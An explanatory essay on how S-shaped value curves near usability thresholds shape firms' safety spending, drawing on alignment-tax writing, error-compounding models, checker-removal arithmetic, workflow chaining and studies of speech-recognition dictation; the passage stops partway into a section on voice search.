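# Steep value curves near capability thresholds and their effect on safety spending

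## What value curves, usability thresholds and safety margins are

A value curve shows how much money a product can earn at each level of performance. For some products, earnings rise steadily as performance improves. Others earn almost nothing until they are good enough for everyday use, and then the next few points of performance bring in most of the money they will ever make. Engineers have described this second pattern in speech recognition, driverless cars and AI models. It matters for safety because a firm often has to give up some performance, time or money to make a product safer, and the shape of the curve affects how much money the firm loses by doing so.

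Suppose a company makes software that drafts replies to patients' messages for medical clinics. In the company's tests, doctors would send 94 of every 100 drafts unchanged. Clinics start buying in large numbers at about 95, because below that level their doctors spend more time checking drafts than they save. The company's engineers have also built a filter against dangerous medical advice. The filter sometimes blocks good advice too, which lowers the score by two points to 92 and leaves the company three points short of the large market instead of one. If each point takes four months of work, the filter delays large-scale sales by eight months. A rival whose software already scores 99 would lose little from the same two-point drop, because it would still be above 95. But clinics might also refuse to buy medical software without such a filter, in which case the company has no market until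 it installs one.

### The S-shaped curve

The company's value curve, which plots yearly earnings against performance, is S-shaped, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The steep part is the usability threshold, the narrow range of performance in which a product goes from hardly used to widely used. Say the software would earn $2 million a year at a score of 92, $5 million at 94, $40 million at 96, $48 million at 97 and $50 million at 99. Losing two points would cost the company $2 million a year from a score of 99, and $35 million from 96. From 94, the immediate loss would be only $3 million a year, but the longer wait for the product to reach 96 would cost more.

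For a single buyer the threshold can be a sharp line. Adner and Levinthal (2001), in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, call it the buyer's functionality threshold: the least performance a product must deliver before that buyer will consider it, whatever the price. A machinist who drills high-precision parts has no use for a loose drill press, however cheap. Buyers differ, though, and the curve for a whole market adds up their separate lines. If N buyers would each pay the same price P, and F(p) is the share of them whose threshold lies at or below performance p, the product earns

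V(p) = N × P × F(p).

The curve is steep where many buyers have similar thresholds. A thousand clinics with much the same workload would produce an almost vertical rise. Photocopying started more gradually because buyers' needs varied widely. Firms that made master plates for offset printing bought the early Xerox machines while ordinary offices still found them too complex and unreliable. Steepness therefore depends on customers as much as on technology, so it can't be inferred from a test score alone.

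Digital cameras are a popular example. According to Mollick (2024), in *Gradually, then Suddenly*, they stayed a niche product until their resolution roughly matched that of a typical Polaroid, then took over the market within a couple of years. Price and other features also changed in those years, so we cannot tell from sales alone how much of the jump came from resolution. Mollick also concedes that thresholds in AI are hard to measure and often come down to users' impressions. An AI model does many jobs, each with its own threshold, so a firm that sells one model for all of them may face a value curve that rises in many small steps or is close to a straight line.

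On the upper flat stretch, buyers already have what they need. Personal computers more than quadrupled in power between 1992 and 1996 while their average price stayed near $2,000, which Adner and Levinthal attribute to buyers' unwillingness to pay much for more power. Cheaper components and competition could also have held the price down, so the figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, wonders whether language models are approaching the same stretch for everyday tasks. Raffel compares them to airliners, which still resemble the Boeing 747 some sixty years later because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the expense.

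A value curve that is flat for the market as a whole can still be steep for each firm in it. Adner and Levinthal point out that satisfied buyers pick the better of two products at the same price. Rivals therefore keep improving their products even when nobody will pay more for the result. In this kind of contest, a firm's reward depends on being ahead of its rivals as well as on how good its product is.

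"Performance" covers both capability and reliability. Capability is how well a system does the work that customers buy it for. Reliability is how often it does that work without a failure that matters. Reliability can count as capability, safety or both. For example, if a clinic's software drafts a reply that states the wrong dose, the error is a product defect and a danger to the patient, so fixing it improves both capability and safety.

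### What a firm gives up for safety

A safety margin is the gap between how a firm operates a product and the point at which serious harm becomes likely. If a driverless car can brake in time at 50 miles an hour and its operator limits it to 35, the margin is 15 miles an hour, and passengers have slower trips. Safety spending is whatever the firm gives up for safety, whether money, performance or time to market. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) includes all three among the sacrifices involved in careful development, and gives a speed limit for self-driving vehicles as an example of lost performance. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, makes nearly the same division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

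A steep value curve affects the monetary cost of safety work least. A $3 million testing programme costs the same wherever the product is on the curve. Leike's example is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. By Leike's rough guess, developing it cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, and most of that expense would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. But if a firm's engineers and computers are already fully occupied, moving them to safety takes them away from capability work, so the firm loses performance or time instead of money.

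Lost performance moves the product to the left along the curve, so a small loss reduces the product's value by roughly the number of points lost times the curve's slope there. Leike suggests measuring how much extra computing the safer model needs, each time someone uses it, to get back to the old score. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the extra computing, or tax, is 100 percent. A firm that can recover the lost performance this way never has to lose more than the cost of the extra computing, however steep the curve.

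*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* shows how small that cost could be. A safeguard that makes an action 100 times as expensive adds only about 10 percent to the total if the firm applies it to one action in a thousand. To do this, the firm has to know beforehand which action is dangerous. Extra computing also can't make up for some losses, such as the car's speed limit.

Delaying a release postpones income without changing the product's eventual performance. A month's delay loses little income if the product is still on the lower flat part of the value curve, but a month of nearly full income if it is just past the threshold. Leike writes that OpenAI took about nine months to turn a raw model into an aligned product for GPT-3, and about three once it could reuse its data and code. Leike does not expect these savings to continue indefinitely, because the same techniques will at some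 point stop working on more capable models.

An externality is harm that falls on people outside the firm and its customers. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, and Askell and colleagues use the case to show that such a fault endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. The value curve shows what buyers will pay, so it leaves out the harm to pedestrians unless that harm costs the firm money through a court, a regulator or a damaged reputation.

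AI developers describe far larger externalities. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, told investors before its 2026 share sale that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence of what Anthropic would pay to avoid the harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

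### The alignment tax and the three kinds of competitiveness

Practitioners were the first to say that the last few points of accuracy matter most. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that people would use speech recognition all the time once it reached 99 percent accuracy. The researcher John Wentworth later argued that most of the value of automation comes from handling the rarest cases, because a person has to stand by until the machine can do so.

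Whether developers would make sacrifices for safety was a separate discussion. In a 2019 talk quoted in Wiktionary, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want), defined an "alignment tax" as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to another AI researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. "Safety tax" is a broader term for the performance, money or time lost by making any system safer.

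*Alignment Tax*, on the online forum LessWrong, explains that nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version if there is no tax, and that the safe version is useless if the tax is at its maximum. Christiano saw two ways to deal with the cases in between: find developers who are willing to accept the tax, or do research that reduces it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists unwillingness to accept the tax among the failures that many safety techniques could share, since a higher tax gives a developer more reason to proceed unsafely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise expects developers to prefer techniques that are simple to add and reduce capability only slightly. Only a record of what developers adopted could confirm these claims about incentives.

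Technical papers often use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards. The dollar value of a lost point depends on where the product is on its value curve.

The tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Leike cautions that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can block legitimate requests. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reasonably concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety reduces usefulness. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt lets the tax vary with capability. That variation matters a lot on an S-shaped value curve, because a large performance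 tax reduces value only slightly on either flat stretch but greatly at the usability threshold.

An alignment tax measures a safe system against an unsafe version of itself, whereas Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, compares a system with its rivals. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive to the extent that its makers can have it ready as soon as the others.

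How much an AI system's completion date, cost and performance matter depends on the contest. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first system past a certain level improves itself so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. A project that finishes 100 days late loses that race even if its system is twice as capable at half the price, while a safe system that reaches the level in time is not disadvantaged by being weaker than its rivals. In another scenario, AI systems take over the economy across several decades, and cost and performance decide which systems succeed, while the date hardly matters.

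Even a firm without rivals would feel all three forms of safety spending. Customers value a weaker model less, high costs discourage the investment, and each day of delay loses sales, as Leike notes. The slope of the value curve and the intensity of competition are therefore separate pressures, though a firm may face both at once.

### Two opposing predictions

One prediction is that a steep value curve discourages safety, because each point of performance near the threshold is worth so much that a firm will resist any measure that reduces performance. Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch. A possible example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were both more widely adopted. The products differed in other respects, and Leike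 calls the link only a correlation. Askell and colleagues add that a company loses most by being cautious when being first is valuable, though they grant that moving first in AI may bring little advantage.

The same curve can also support the opposite prediction, that steepness rewards safety. If customers will not use an unsafe product, the product must be safe as well as capable to cross the threshold, and the firm gains the whole jump in value by making it safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives the example of autonomous vehicles, which consumers are unlikely to buy unless both performance and safety are high. Regulators can also set such a threshold. In an example from Adner and Levinthal, electricity producers in California need cleaner generating stations than producers in North Dakota to be certified.

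The mechanism works only if buyers can tell how safe a product is and the firm expects to deal with them for long enough to care about its reputation. Askell and colleagues doubt that the first condition holds for complex machine-learning systems, because buyers cannot inspect them. The mechanism does not cover externalities even when buyers are well informed, because the people at risk are not the ones paying.

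*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The firms bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad advice. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. The provider may invest too little because its fees do not fully compensate it for the benefits. This favours the second prediction for customer-facing firms, but only for everyday errors, since the paper excludes catastrophic risks. The paper also assumes that more safety investment never makes the product less useful, which removes the trade-off that the first prediction depends on.

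The two predictions differ most over a firm just short of its threshold. If the first is right, the firm would cut its safety margin to gain the missing points, and perhaps rebuild it after reaching the upper flat stretch. If the second is right, the firm would spend heavily on safety, at least on the kinds that customers and regulators can see. Testing the predictions requires evidence of what firms in that position did. Sales figures can't show which prediction is right, because both start from a steep curve.

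## Why a small gain in reliability can release most of the value

Engineers usually improve a product gradually, but the amount customers will pay for it can rise suddenly. One explanation is that a single mistake in a long task can spoil everything after it, so a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing the task correctly. Another is that customers have to pay people to check a machine's work until it is reliable enough to run alone. Customers may also have to reorganize their own work before a better machine is of much use to them, and they tend to make such changes in large steps.

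### Errors compound over long tasks

The economist Michael Kremer described the basic arithmetic in 1993. Kremer's model takes its name from the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Its main idea, as the economist Joshua Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, is that production can depend on several essential activities, so that one weak link reduces the value of the whole. In a simplified form, if a perfect product is worth B and its n tasks have qualities q₁ to qₙ between 0 and 1, the product is worth

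V = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Because the qualities multiply, improving one task is worth more when the other tasks already go well. For a $100 product with ten tasks, raising the quality of one task from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 54 cents if the other nine are at 0.80, and $3.65 if they are at 0.99.

The same multiplication applies to a machine that works through a task step by step. Step accuracy, p, is the probability that the machine gets one step right. If p never changes and a single mistake ruins the task, the machine completes t steps with probability p^t. Horizon length, H, is the number of steps it can complete in a row at a stated success rate s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set p^H equal to s and solve for H:

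H = ln s / ln p.

| Step accuracy | Horizon length at 50% success | Horizon length at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 95% | 14 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps |

At high accuracy, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. In the table, raising step accuracy from 90 to 95 percent adds seven steps to the horizon at 50 percent success, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent adds more than 600. The horizon also depends on how much risk of failure the customer will accept. A system with 99.9 percent step accuracy can take on a 693-step job for a customer who accepts a 50 percent chance of success, but only a 105-step job for one who needs a 90 percent chance.

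Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is. As step accuracy rises from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92, 96, 98 and then 99 percent, the horizon at 50 percent success doubles each time. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, but it still doubles the length of job the machine can do.

The value curve is S-shaped when a customer has a job of fixed length. A growing horizon doesn't produce that shape by itself, because H keeps rising and never levels off. A machine finishes a 100-step job 0.6 percent of the time at 95 percent step accuracy, 37 percent of the time at 99 percent, and 90 percent of the time at 99.9 percent. This assumes that the customer can't divide the job. If a person can cheaply check the work after every ten steps, a much weaker machine is good enough. Sinha and colleagues suggest only that economic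 value may be linked to task length, by analogy with workers who are paid for their time.

The formula also assumes constant step accuracy, which real models don't have. To measure how accuracy changes, Sinha and colleagues devised a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each language model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69.

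To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers of their own. When these answers were all correct, models were still somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests they have trouble with long inputs. Accuracy fell further as the researchers included more mistakes. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make errors when its input contains its own earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had nearly overcome the trouble with long inputs, but not self-conditioning. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

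Where self-conditioning occurs, early accuracy is worth more than the formula implies, because one error makes errors more likely at every later step. Self-correction has the opposite effect, because the formula assumes that any error ruins the whole job. A coding system that runs its program, detects the failure and repairs it can finish a long job even with mediocre accuracy per step. The value curve should therefore be less steep for work whose mistakes are easy to notice and undo.

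Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions leading models of 2025 could carry out in a single turn with at least 80 percent success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If step accuracy were constant, the 18-fold gap between GPT-5 and Gemini would correspond to accuracies of 99.99 and 99.81 percent, a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point. This conversion is rough because a model could in principle do many of the additions in parallel. Adding numbers is also far simpler than most paid work, and the researchers consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They did, however, find self-conditioning in more realistic tests such as simulated online shopping.

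### Removing the person who checks

Suppose a person does a task for $10. An AI system can attempt it for 50 cents, and a person can check the result for $4. The checker finds every error, and someone then redoes the task for $10. An error that nobody catches costs the company $200. If the system makes errors at a rate e, the average cost of a task is

with checking: $0.50 + $4 + $10 × e

without checking: $0.50 + $200 × e.

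The two costs are equal when e is 4/190, or about 2.1 percent.

| Reliability | Cost with checking | Cost without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $5.50 | $20.50 |
| 95% | $5.00 | $10.50 |
| 97.9% | $4.71 | $4.70 |
| 99% | $4.60 | $2.50 |
| 99.9% | $4.51 | $0.70 |

Between 90 and 95 percent reliability, the company keeps the checker, and each additional percentage point saves 10 cents a task. Above 97.9 percent, it drops the checker, and each additional point saves about $2, roughly twenty times as much, although the system is improving no faster than before.

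In this example, eliminating the last 2.1 percentage points of error still doesn't release most of the value. A perfect system would save $9.50 a task, and the company saves $5.29 of that before it stops checking. The share that comes from the last points depends on how much checking costs compared with doing the task. If a check costs $9 instead of $4, supervised use saves almost nothing, the company stops checking at an error rate of 4.7 percent, and nearly all of the $9.50 comes from eliminating the last 4.7 points.

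The cost of an uncaught error moves the threshold as well. With checking cost c, redoing cost r and uncaught-error cost L, the company stops checking when

e < c / (L − r).

If each error cost $2,000, the company in the first example would keep its checker until the error rate fell to 0.2 percent. But the company counts only the part of L that it has to pay. If it pays $50 of the $200 and third parties bear the rest, it stops checking at 90 percent reliability, when errors cause an average of $20 of harm per task. Greater reliability makes the system itself safer, but a firm may respond by removing the person who was catching the remaining errors.

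Wentworth's argument about the value of rare events fits the version in which checking takes a lot of time. His main example is a car whose driver has to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. The driver must watch the road on all hundred trips, so supervising the car takes about as much time as driving it. Wentworth guesses that this car would provide less than a tenth of the value of a fully driverless one, and perhaps less than a hundredth.

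He had seen this problem at a mortgage start-up. The company could automate roughly 90 percent of the conditions for approving a loan, but most applications had something odd, such as a half-finished roof repair or a former spouse on the title. This is unsurprising because the probabilities compound. If an application has 20 independent conditions and each has a 90 percent chance of being routine, only 12 percent of applications can go through without a human.

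Wentworth's argument applies when a person has to stay available for the rare cases and cannot look after many machines at once. One obstacle is speed, because a driver has to react within seconds and the start-up wanted to offer instant approvals. Another is context, because a loan officer may need to understand the whole application to settle one item in it. Neither obstacle applies to a parcel-sorting machine, which can set aside the 1 percent of labels it cannot read. One clerk can deal with the rejects from many machines, so automating 99 percent of the job saves close to 99 percent of the labour.

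A system that flags its doubtful answers also makes the transition more gradual. In the example of the $10 task with a $4 check, suppose the system has a 5 percent error rate but flags one task in five for checking, including nine-tenths of those it gets wrong. The average cost is then $2.75, compared with $5.00 when a person checks everything. The company therefore gets much of the value of removing the checker well before the system reaches 97.9 percent reliability.

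How quickly a firm can reach the threshold is separate from how much it gains there. In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth argues that engineers cannot eliminate rare failures by fixing them one at a time. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact in new ways, he counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where a fault could occur. Ignoring the order of the six leaves about 1.2 billion, still far too many to patch individually. One commenter replies that a large number of possible faults doesn't make them likely. Another points out that big technology companies build complex software by releasing it with bugs and then fixing them.

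Wentworth accepts the point about software but thinks it applies only to products whose failures are tolerable. His counterexample is Knight Capital, which was the largest high-frequency trader in American shares. In August 2012, someone at the firm accidentally connected a test program to the real market, where it placed random orders for about 45 minutes and ruined the company. If Wentworth is right about rare failures, each remaining point of reliability costs a firm near its threshold more, as well as earning it more. A safety measure that lowers reliability by half a point could then cause a long delay.

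### Customers reorganise their work in jumps

A customer may use a better machine in the old way for some time before changing how the work is done around it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build a mathematical model of that choice. They treat production as a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have an AI system do it and then check the output. The firm can also give the AI several steps in a row and check only the final result, an arrangement that the economists call an AI chain. Whenever an attempt fails, the worker has the AI repeat the whole chain. If t is the time needed to prompt the AI and check its output once, and q₁ to qₙ are its chances of success at each step, then

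expected time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

A longer chain needs fewer checks but fails more often. Suppose t is four minutes and the AI succeeds at each of two steps 90 percent of the time. Separate checks take 8.9 minutes in total, and a chain takes 4.9. At a 40 percent success rate, separate checks take 20 minutes and a chain takes 25. Chaining these two steps becomes worthwhile once the AI succeeds at each step more than half the time.

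Demirer and colleagues consider a firm whose work has two steps, as AI quality α rises from 0 to 1. By hand, the steps take 6 and 8 units of time. The 6-unit step is much harder for the AI, which succeeds at it with probability α¹¹ and at the other with probability α. The firm uses no AI until α reaches 0.5. From there to about 0.92 it uses AI only for the easier step, and above that it has the AI do both steps in a chain. Total time falls from 14 units at 0.5 to about 10.3 where chaining begins, then to 4 when the AI is perfect. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 saves 1.3 units, from 0.8 to 0.9 saves 0.6, and from 0.9 to 1 saves 6.4.

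These are the paper's non-monotone gains, where the benefit of better AI shrinks for a while and then jumps. The firm switches at the quality where both arrangements take equally long, so total time doesn't drop suddenly, but the time saved by the next improvement jumps. The $10 task behaves the same way because, at the threshold, it costs the same with or without a checker. Both mechanisms therefore bend a customer's value curve without causing a sudden jump in value.

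The order of the steps matters as well as their difficulty. In another example from the paper, a firm has two steps that the AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The firm does everything by hand if the good and bad steps alternate, but if the two good steps are adjacent, it chains them and gives the AI half of the work. A firm may even give the AI a step that the AI usually gets wrong. In a three-step example, the AI succeeds at the middle step only 30 percent of the time, but chaining all three steps takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if the firm assigns each step separately to a person or the AI, whichever is faster at it.

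To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined records of how people use Anthropic's AI with lists of the tasks that make up jobs and business processes. Steps done by AI appear next to each other more often than they would by chance. A step is also more likely to be done by AI in workflows where its neighbours are. AI does a smaller share of the steps in workflows where the steps suited to it are more scattered. A language model put the tasks in order for part of this work, but the results also hold for processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. The findings support chaining, but they don't show firms reorganising when AI quality crosses a threshold. The model also assumes that workers recognise every failed attempt, so it leaves out losses from errors that get past the final check.

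Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, start from Kremer's multiplication and similarly conclude that firms may have to adopt several kinds of automation together, even when the quality of each improves smoothly. For example, a product that would be worth $100 if perfect depends on two tasks. Workers do each at quality 0.5, so the product is worth $25. A tool for either task costs $25. If the tools have a quality of 0.9, buying one raises the product's value by only $20, but buying both raises it by $56 and costs $50. At a quality of 0.85, buying both would lose money. The firm therefore goes from no tools to two as quality passes about 0.87, and both suppliers start selling to it at the same time.

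*Workflows and Automation* derives lumpy gains from learning. In its model, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, so workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could already handle. Automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little output, and automating the rest adds more.

But partial automation can also be valuable in Gans and Goldfarb's model, because a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the others and does them better. Gans's example is a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can put more care into strategy. Wentworth's driver gets no comparable benefit, because watching the road still takes their attention. Automating 90 percent of a job can therefore be worth a great deal or very little, depending on whether the worker can do something useful with the time.

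### Different users can smooth the curve

The calculations above describe one customer at a time, but customers differ. Suppose that everyone in a market faces the costs of the $10 task, except that an uncaught error costs some of them $50, some $200, some $2,000 and some $20,000. They would stop checking at reliabilities of 90, 97.9, 99.8 and 99.98 percent respectively. Each customer's value curve bends sharply at a different reliability, so the seller's income grows in stages as the product improves. Firms with different workflows would likewise reorganise at different levels of AI quality. Demirer and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, an economy made up of such firms has one of the standard smooth production functions, without the jumps.

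A comment under *What's Hard About Long Tails?* suggests several things that could keep customers' thresholds close together. The commenter is probably the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, since the comment refers to an argument about reversible actions that closely resembles one Shah made in the Alignment Newsletter. Some failures are so dangerous that hardly anyone will accept them. Others are unlikely in any one use but still happen often to each user. For example, a car that broke down every 10,000 miles would strand many owners several times a year. And people who build products on top of another product need it to work nearly all the time. The commenter would not use Google Docs if it had a 0.1 percent chance of failing to save a document.

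The commenter guesses that a product in such a market might capture 1 percent of its potential customers at a failure rate of 0.1 percent, 50 percent at 0.01 percent, and 99 percent at 0.001 percent. Wentworth agreed with this account, which is more optimistic than his own about the engineering because a firm that only has to reach a certain failure rate may be able to get there by testing and fixing. The commenter adds that the first sales attract investment, which reduces failures further and brings in more customers.

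Nearly all of this imagined market lies between 99.9 and 99.999 percent reliability, a range of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but crossing it may take years of engineering. If each tenfold cut in failures takes two years, the product needs four years to go from 1 percent of the market to 99 percent. Even so, a safety measure that doubled the failure rate would cut a firm's share of the market from 50 percent to about 20 percent, assuming a smooth S-shaped curve through the three figures.

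## Speech recognition: when dictation becomes worth using

In 2015, Andrew Ng told an audience in Sydney that speech recognition was about 95 percent accurate, and that getting one word in twenty wrong made it too annoying to use often. He said that as accuracy rose to 98, 99 and then 99.9 percent, everyone in the room would go from barely using it to using it all the time. CIO Australia's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition* quotes him calling 99 percent "a game changer". *The Way We Interact With Technology Is About to Change Fundamentally* (Eadicicco, 2016) reports that the investor Mary Meeker also set 99 percent as the requirement in 2016, when systems from Google, Baidu and the start-up Hound were about 90 percent accurate. Ng was still giving the 99 percent figure in 2017, according to Business Standard.

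Ng was forecasting a usability threshold. He had a stake in the forecast because Baidu was building a speech recogniser, and he gave no data on users. For the forecast to be right, people must lose a lot of time to errors even at 95 percent accuracy, and use must have risen sharply as the errors disappeared.

### How much time errors cost

People speak faster than they type, but each error interrupts them. They have to notice it, select the word and replace it, so

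time per correct word = speaking time + error rate × correction time.

Suppose someone speaks 150 words a minute, or one every 0.4 seconds, and takes 15 seconds to correct each error. At 90 percent accuracy, the average word takes 0.4 + 0.1 × 15 = 1.9 seconds, so they produce about 32 correct words a minute.

| Accuracy | Correct words a minute, 15-second corrections | Correct words a minute, 4-second corrections |
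|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32 | 75 |
| 95% | 52 | 100 |
| 98% | 86 | 125 |
| 99% | 109 | 136 |
| 99.9% | 145 | 149 |

Going from 95 to 99 percent accuracy more than doubles the user's speed when corrections are slow and adds about a third when they are quick. Ng's four points are therefore worth much more to people who find errors hard to fix.

The last few points of accuracy are worth more to people who type well, because dictation has to be more accurate to be faster than their typing. If each correction takes 15 seconds, dictation becomes faster than typing at about 83 percent accuracy for someone who types 20 words a minute, 93 percent for someone who types 40, 98 percent for someone who types 80, and nearly 99 percent for someone who types about 100. If speed were all that mattered, people would take up dictation gradually as accuracy improved, starting with the slowest typists.

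### What people managed in tests

Early dictation software was slower than typing. In 1999 Karat and colleagues trained 24 people on commercial programs and had them copy and compose text in a single session. In a parallel test, four researchers used each of three programs for their own work over ten sessions. *Speech Error Correction* (Larson and Mowatt, 2003) gives copying speeds of 32.5 correct words a minute by keyboard, 13.6 for people new to dictation and 25.1 after long use. Experienced users were almost twice as fast as beginners on the same kind of software, but four researchers are not a representative sample of the public.

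Corrections took so long partly because the software misrecognized them too. Almost a third of corrections fixed errors caused by an earlier attempt, for example when the program typed a command instead of executing it. People most often just repeated the word, which worked less than half the time.

Larson and Mowatt, who worked at Microsoft, found the same thing in their own test. Twelve people with no experience of dictation read out paragraphs of about 90 words from an old western novel. Dictating a paragraph took 53 seconds on average, a rate of 102 words a minute. Correcting it took another 544 seconds, which brought the rate down to roughly 10. The researchers deliberately chose a microphone that would produce more errors, so the test exaggerates the problem. Correction took 314 seconds when people clicked on an on-screen keyboard and 1,029 when they had to select each wrong word by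 voice.

Suhm, Myers and Waibel (1999), in *Model-based and Empirical Evaluation of Multimodal Interactive Error Correction*, had already built a model of these delays at Carnegie Mellon and Karlsruhe universities. One attempt at a correction takes some overhead, for finding the error and starting to fix it, plus the time to enter the word and wait for the computer. If the computer understands a share CA of attempts, the user needs 1/CA attempts on average, so

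correction time = (overhead + entry time × recognition delay) / CA.

The recognition delay is 1 if the computer keeps up with the user. In that case, with an overhead of three seconds, saying a word again takes 4.3 seconds. But the researchers' recogniser got only 36 percent of repeated words right, so fixing an error this way takes 12 seconds on average. Spelling the word aloud takes longer per attempt, at 5.3 seconds, but the recogniser got 80 percent of spelled words right, so the average falls to 6.6 seconds.

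The correction method can therefore matter as much as accuracy. Suhm's *Empirical Evaluation of Interactive Multimodal Error Correction*, an earlier study of six experienced computer users, predicted how fast they could produce text with a recogniser that was 90 percent accurate. If they could correct errors only by repeating the words, they would manage 34 words a minute, slower than their typing speed of about 40. If they could make corrections with a keyboard and mouse, they would reach 78. The recogniser they used was less accurate than that in practice. It scored 94 percent on a standard benchmark with unlimited computing time, but 81 percent when it had to work at close to the speed of speech and 73 percent when the six people used it.

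In *Speech recognition in the human–computer interface*, Rebman, Aiken and Cegielski (2003) found that people produced more than twice as much text by voice as by typing in the same time, but that this did not make up for the inaccuracy and the annoyance of fixing so many errors. Part of the harm from an error may be irritation, which the formula leaves out. One reason for the irritation, which Larson and Mowatt mention, is that the computer makes the errors in dictation, whereas typing errors are usually the typist's own fault.

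Phones made dictation look much better, because typing on them is slow. In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages*, Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues (2016) tested 48 university students, half of them native speakers of English and half of Mandarin. Each student copied 50 short phrases into an iPhone by typing and 50 by speaking to Baidu's recogniser, and could correct the spoken text by voice or keyboard. English speakers averaged 153 words a minute by voice and 52 by typing, while Mandarin speakers averaged 123 by voice and 43 by typing.

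The recogniser initially got 4.4 percent of English characters and 9.9 percent of Mandarin characters wrong. Researchers usually count wrong words instead, so the comparison is rough, but this is about the 95 percent accuracy that Ng, who co-wrote the paper, had called too annoying for frequent use. At that accuracy, dictation was already three times as fast as typing.

However, the students sat in a quiet room and copied phrases without punctuation instead of composing their own. Brown, in *Voice recognition for English and Mandarin typing revisited*, objects that an iPhone's on-screen keyboard is a weak baseline, and that the researchers did not tell participants how to balance speed against accuracy. The students left slightly more errors in their English text when they dictated it (0.55 percent) than when they typed it (0.35 percent). The original paper presents its speeds as an upper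 limit and cites an earlier study in which seven of eight new users had abandoned dictation after six months.

### Some tasks tolerate many more errors than others

Researchers can look for a threshold directly by controlling how many errors people see. In *Effects of Automated Transcription Quality on Non-native Speakers' Comprehension* (2009), Pan, Jiang and colleagues at IBM showed Chinese speakers English videos with live captions of varying quality, then tested their comprehension. In a pilot with six people, captions with a word error rate of 35 percent were worse than no captions, and half of the viewers found them distracting enough to get in the way. At 20 percent, 24 students did slightly better than without captions, though the difference could have been due to chance. At 10 percent, the improvement was clear.

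So the captions went from harmful to mildly useful somewhere between error rates of 35 and 20 percent. Munteanu, Penn and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring the acceptable word error rate of machine-generated webcast transcripts*, found no such turning point when people used transcripts to answer questions about recorded lectures. People's performance fell in a straight line as errors increased, and transcripts with error rates up to 25 percent were acceptable. The difference may be because someone searching a recording can go back over a confusing passage, while a viewer of live captions has to keep up.

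Ng's threshold of 1 percent is far stricter than any of these. Pan and colleagues cite a study of spoken travel-booking systems in which callers could complete their task even when the system got half of the words wrong, because it could ask again. Captions, searches and dictated letters therefore have very different thresholds.

### Voice search and smart speakers

Another of Ng's forecasts is easier to check. In September 2014, he said that speech or images would make up half of all search queries within five years (Price, 2014, *AI Expert Predicts Half of Web Searches Will Soon be Speech*). At the time, people spoke about 10 percent of Baidu's queries, according to Brodie Clark's account of the forecast's origins.

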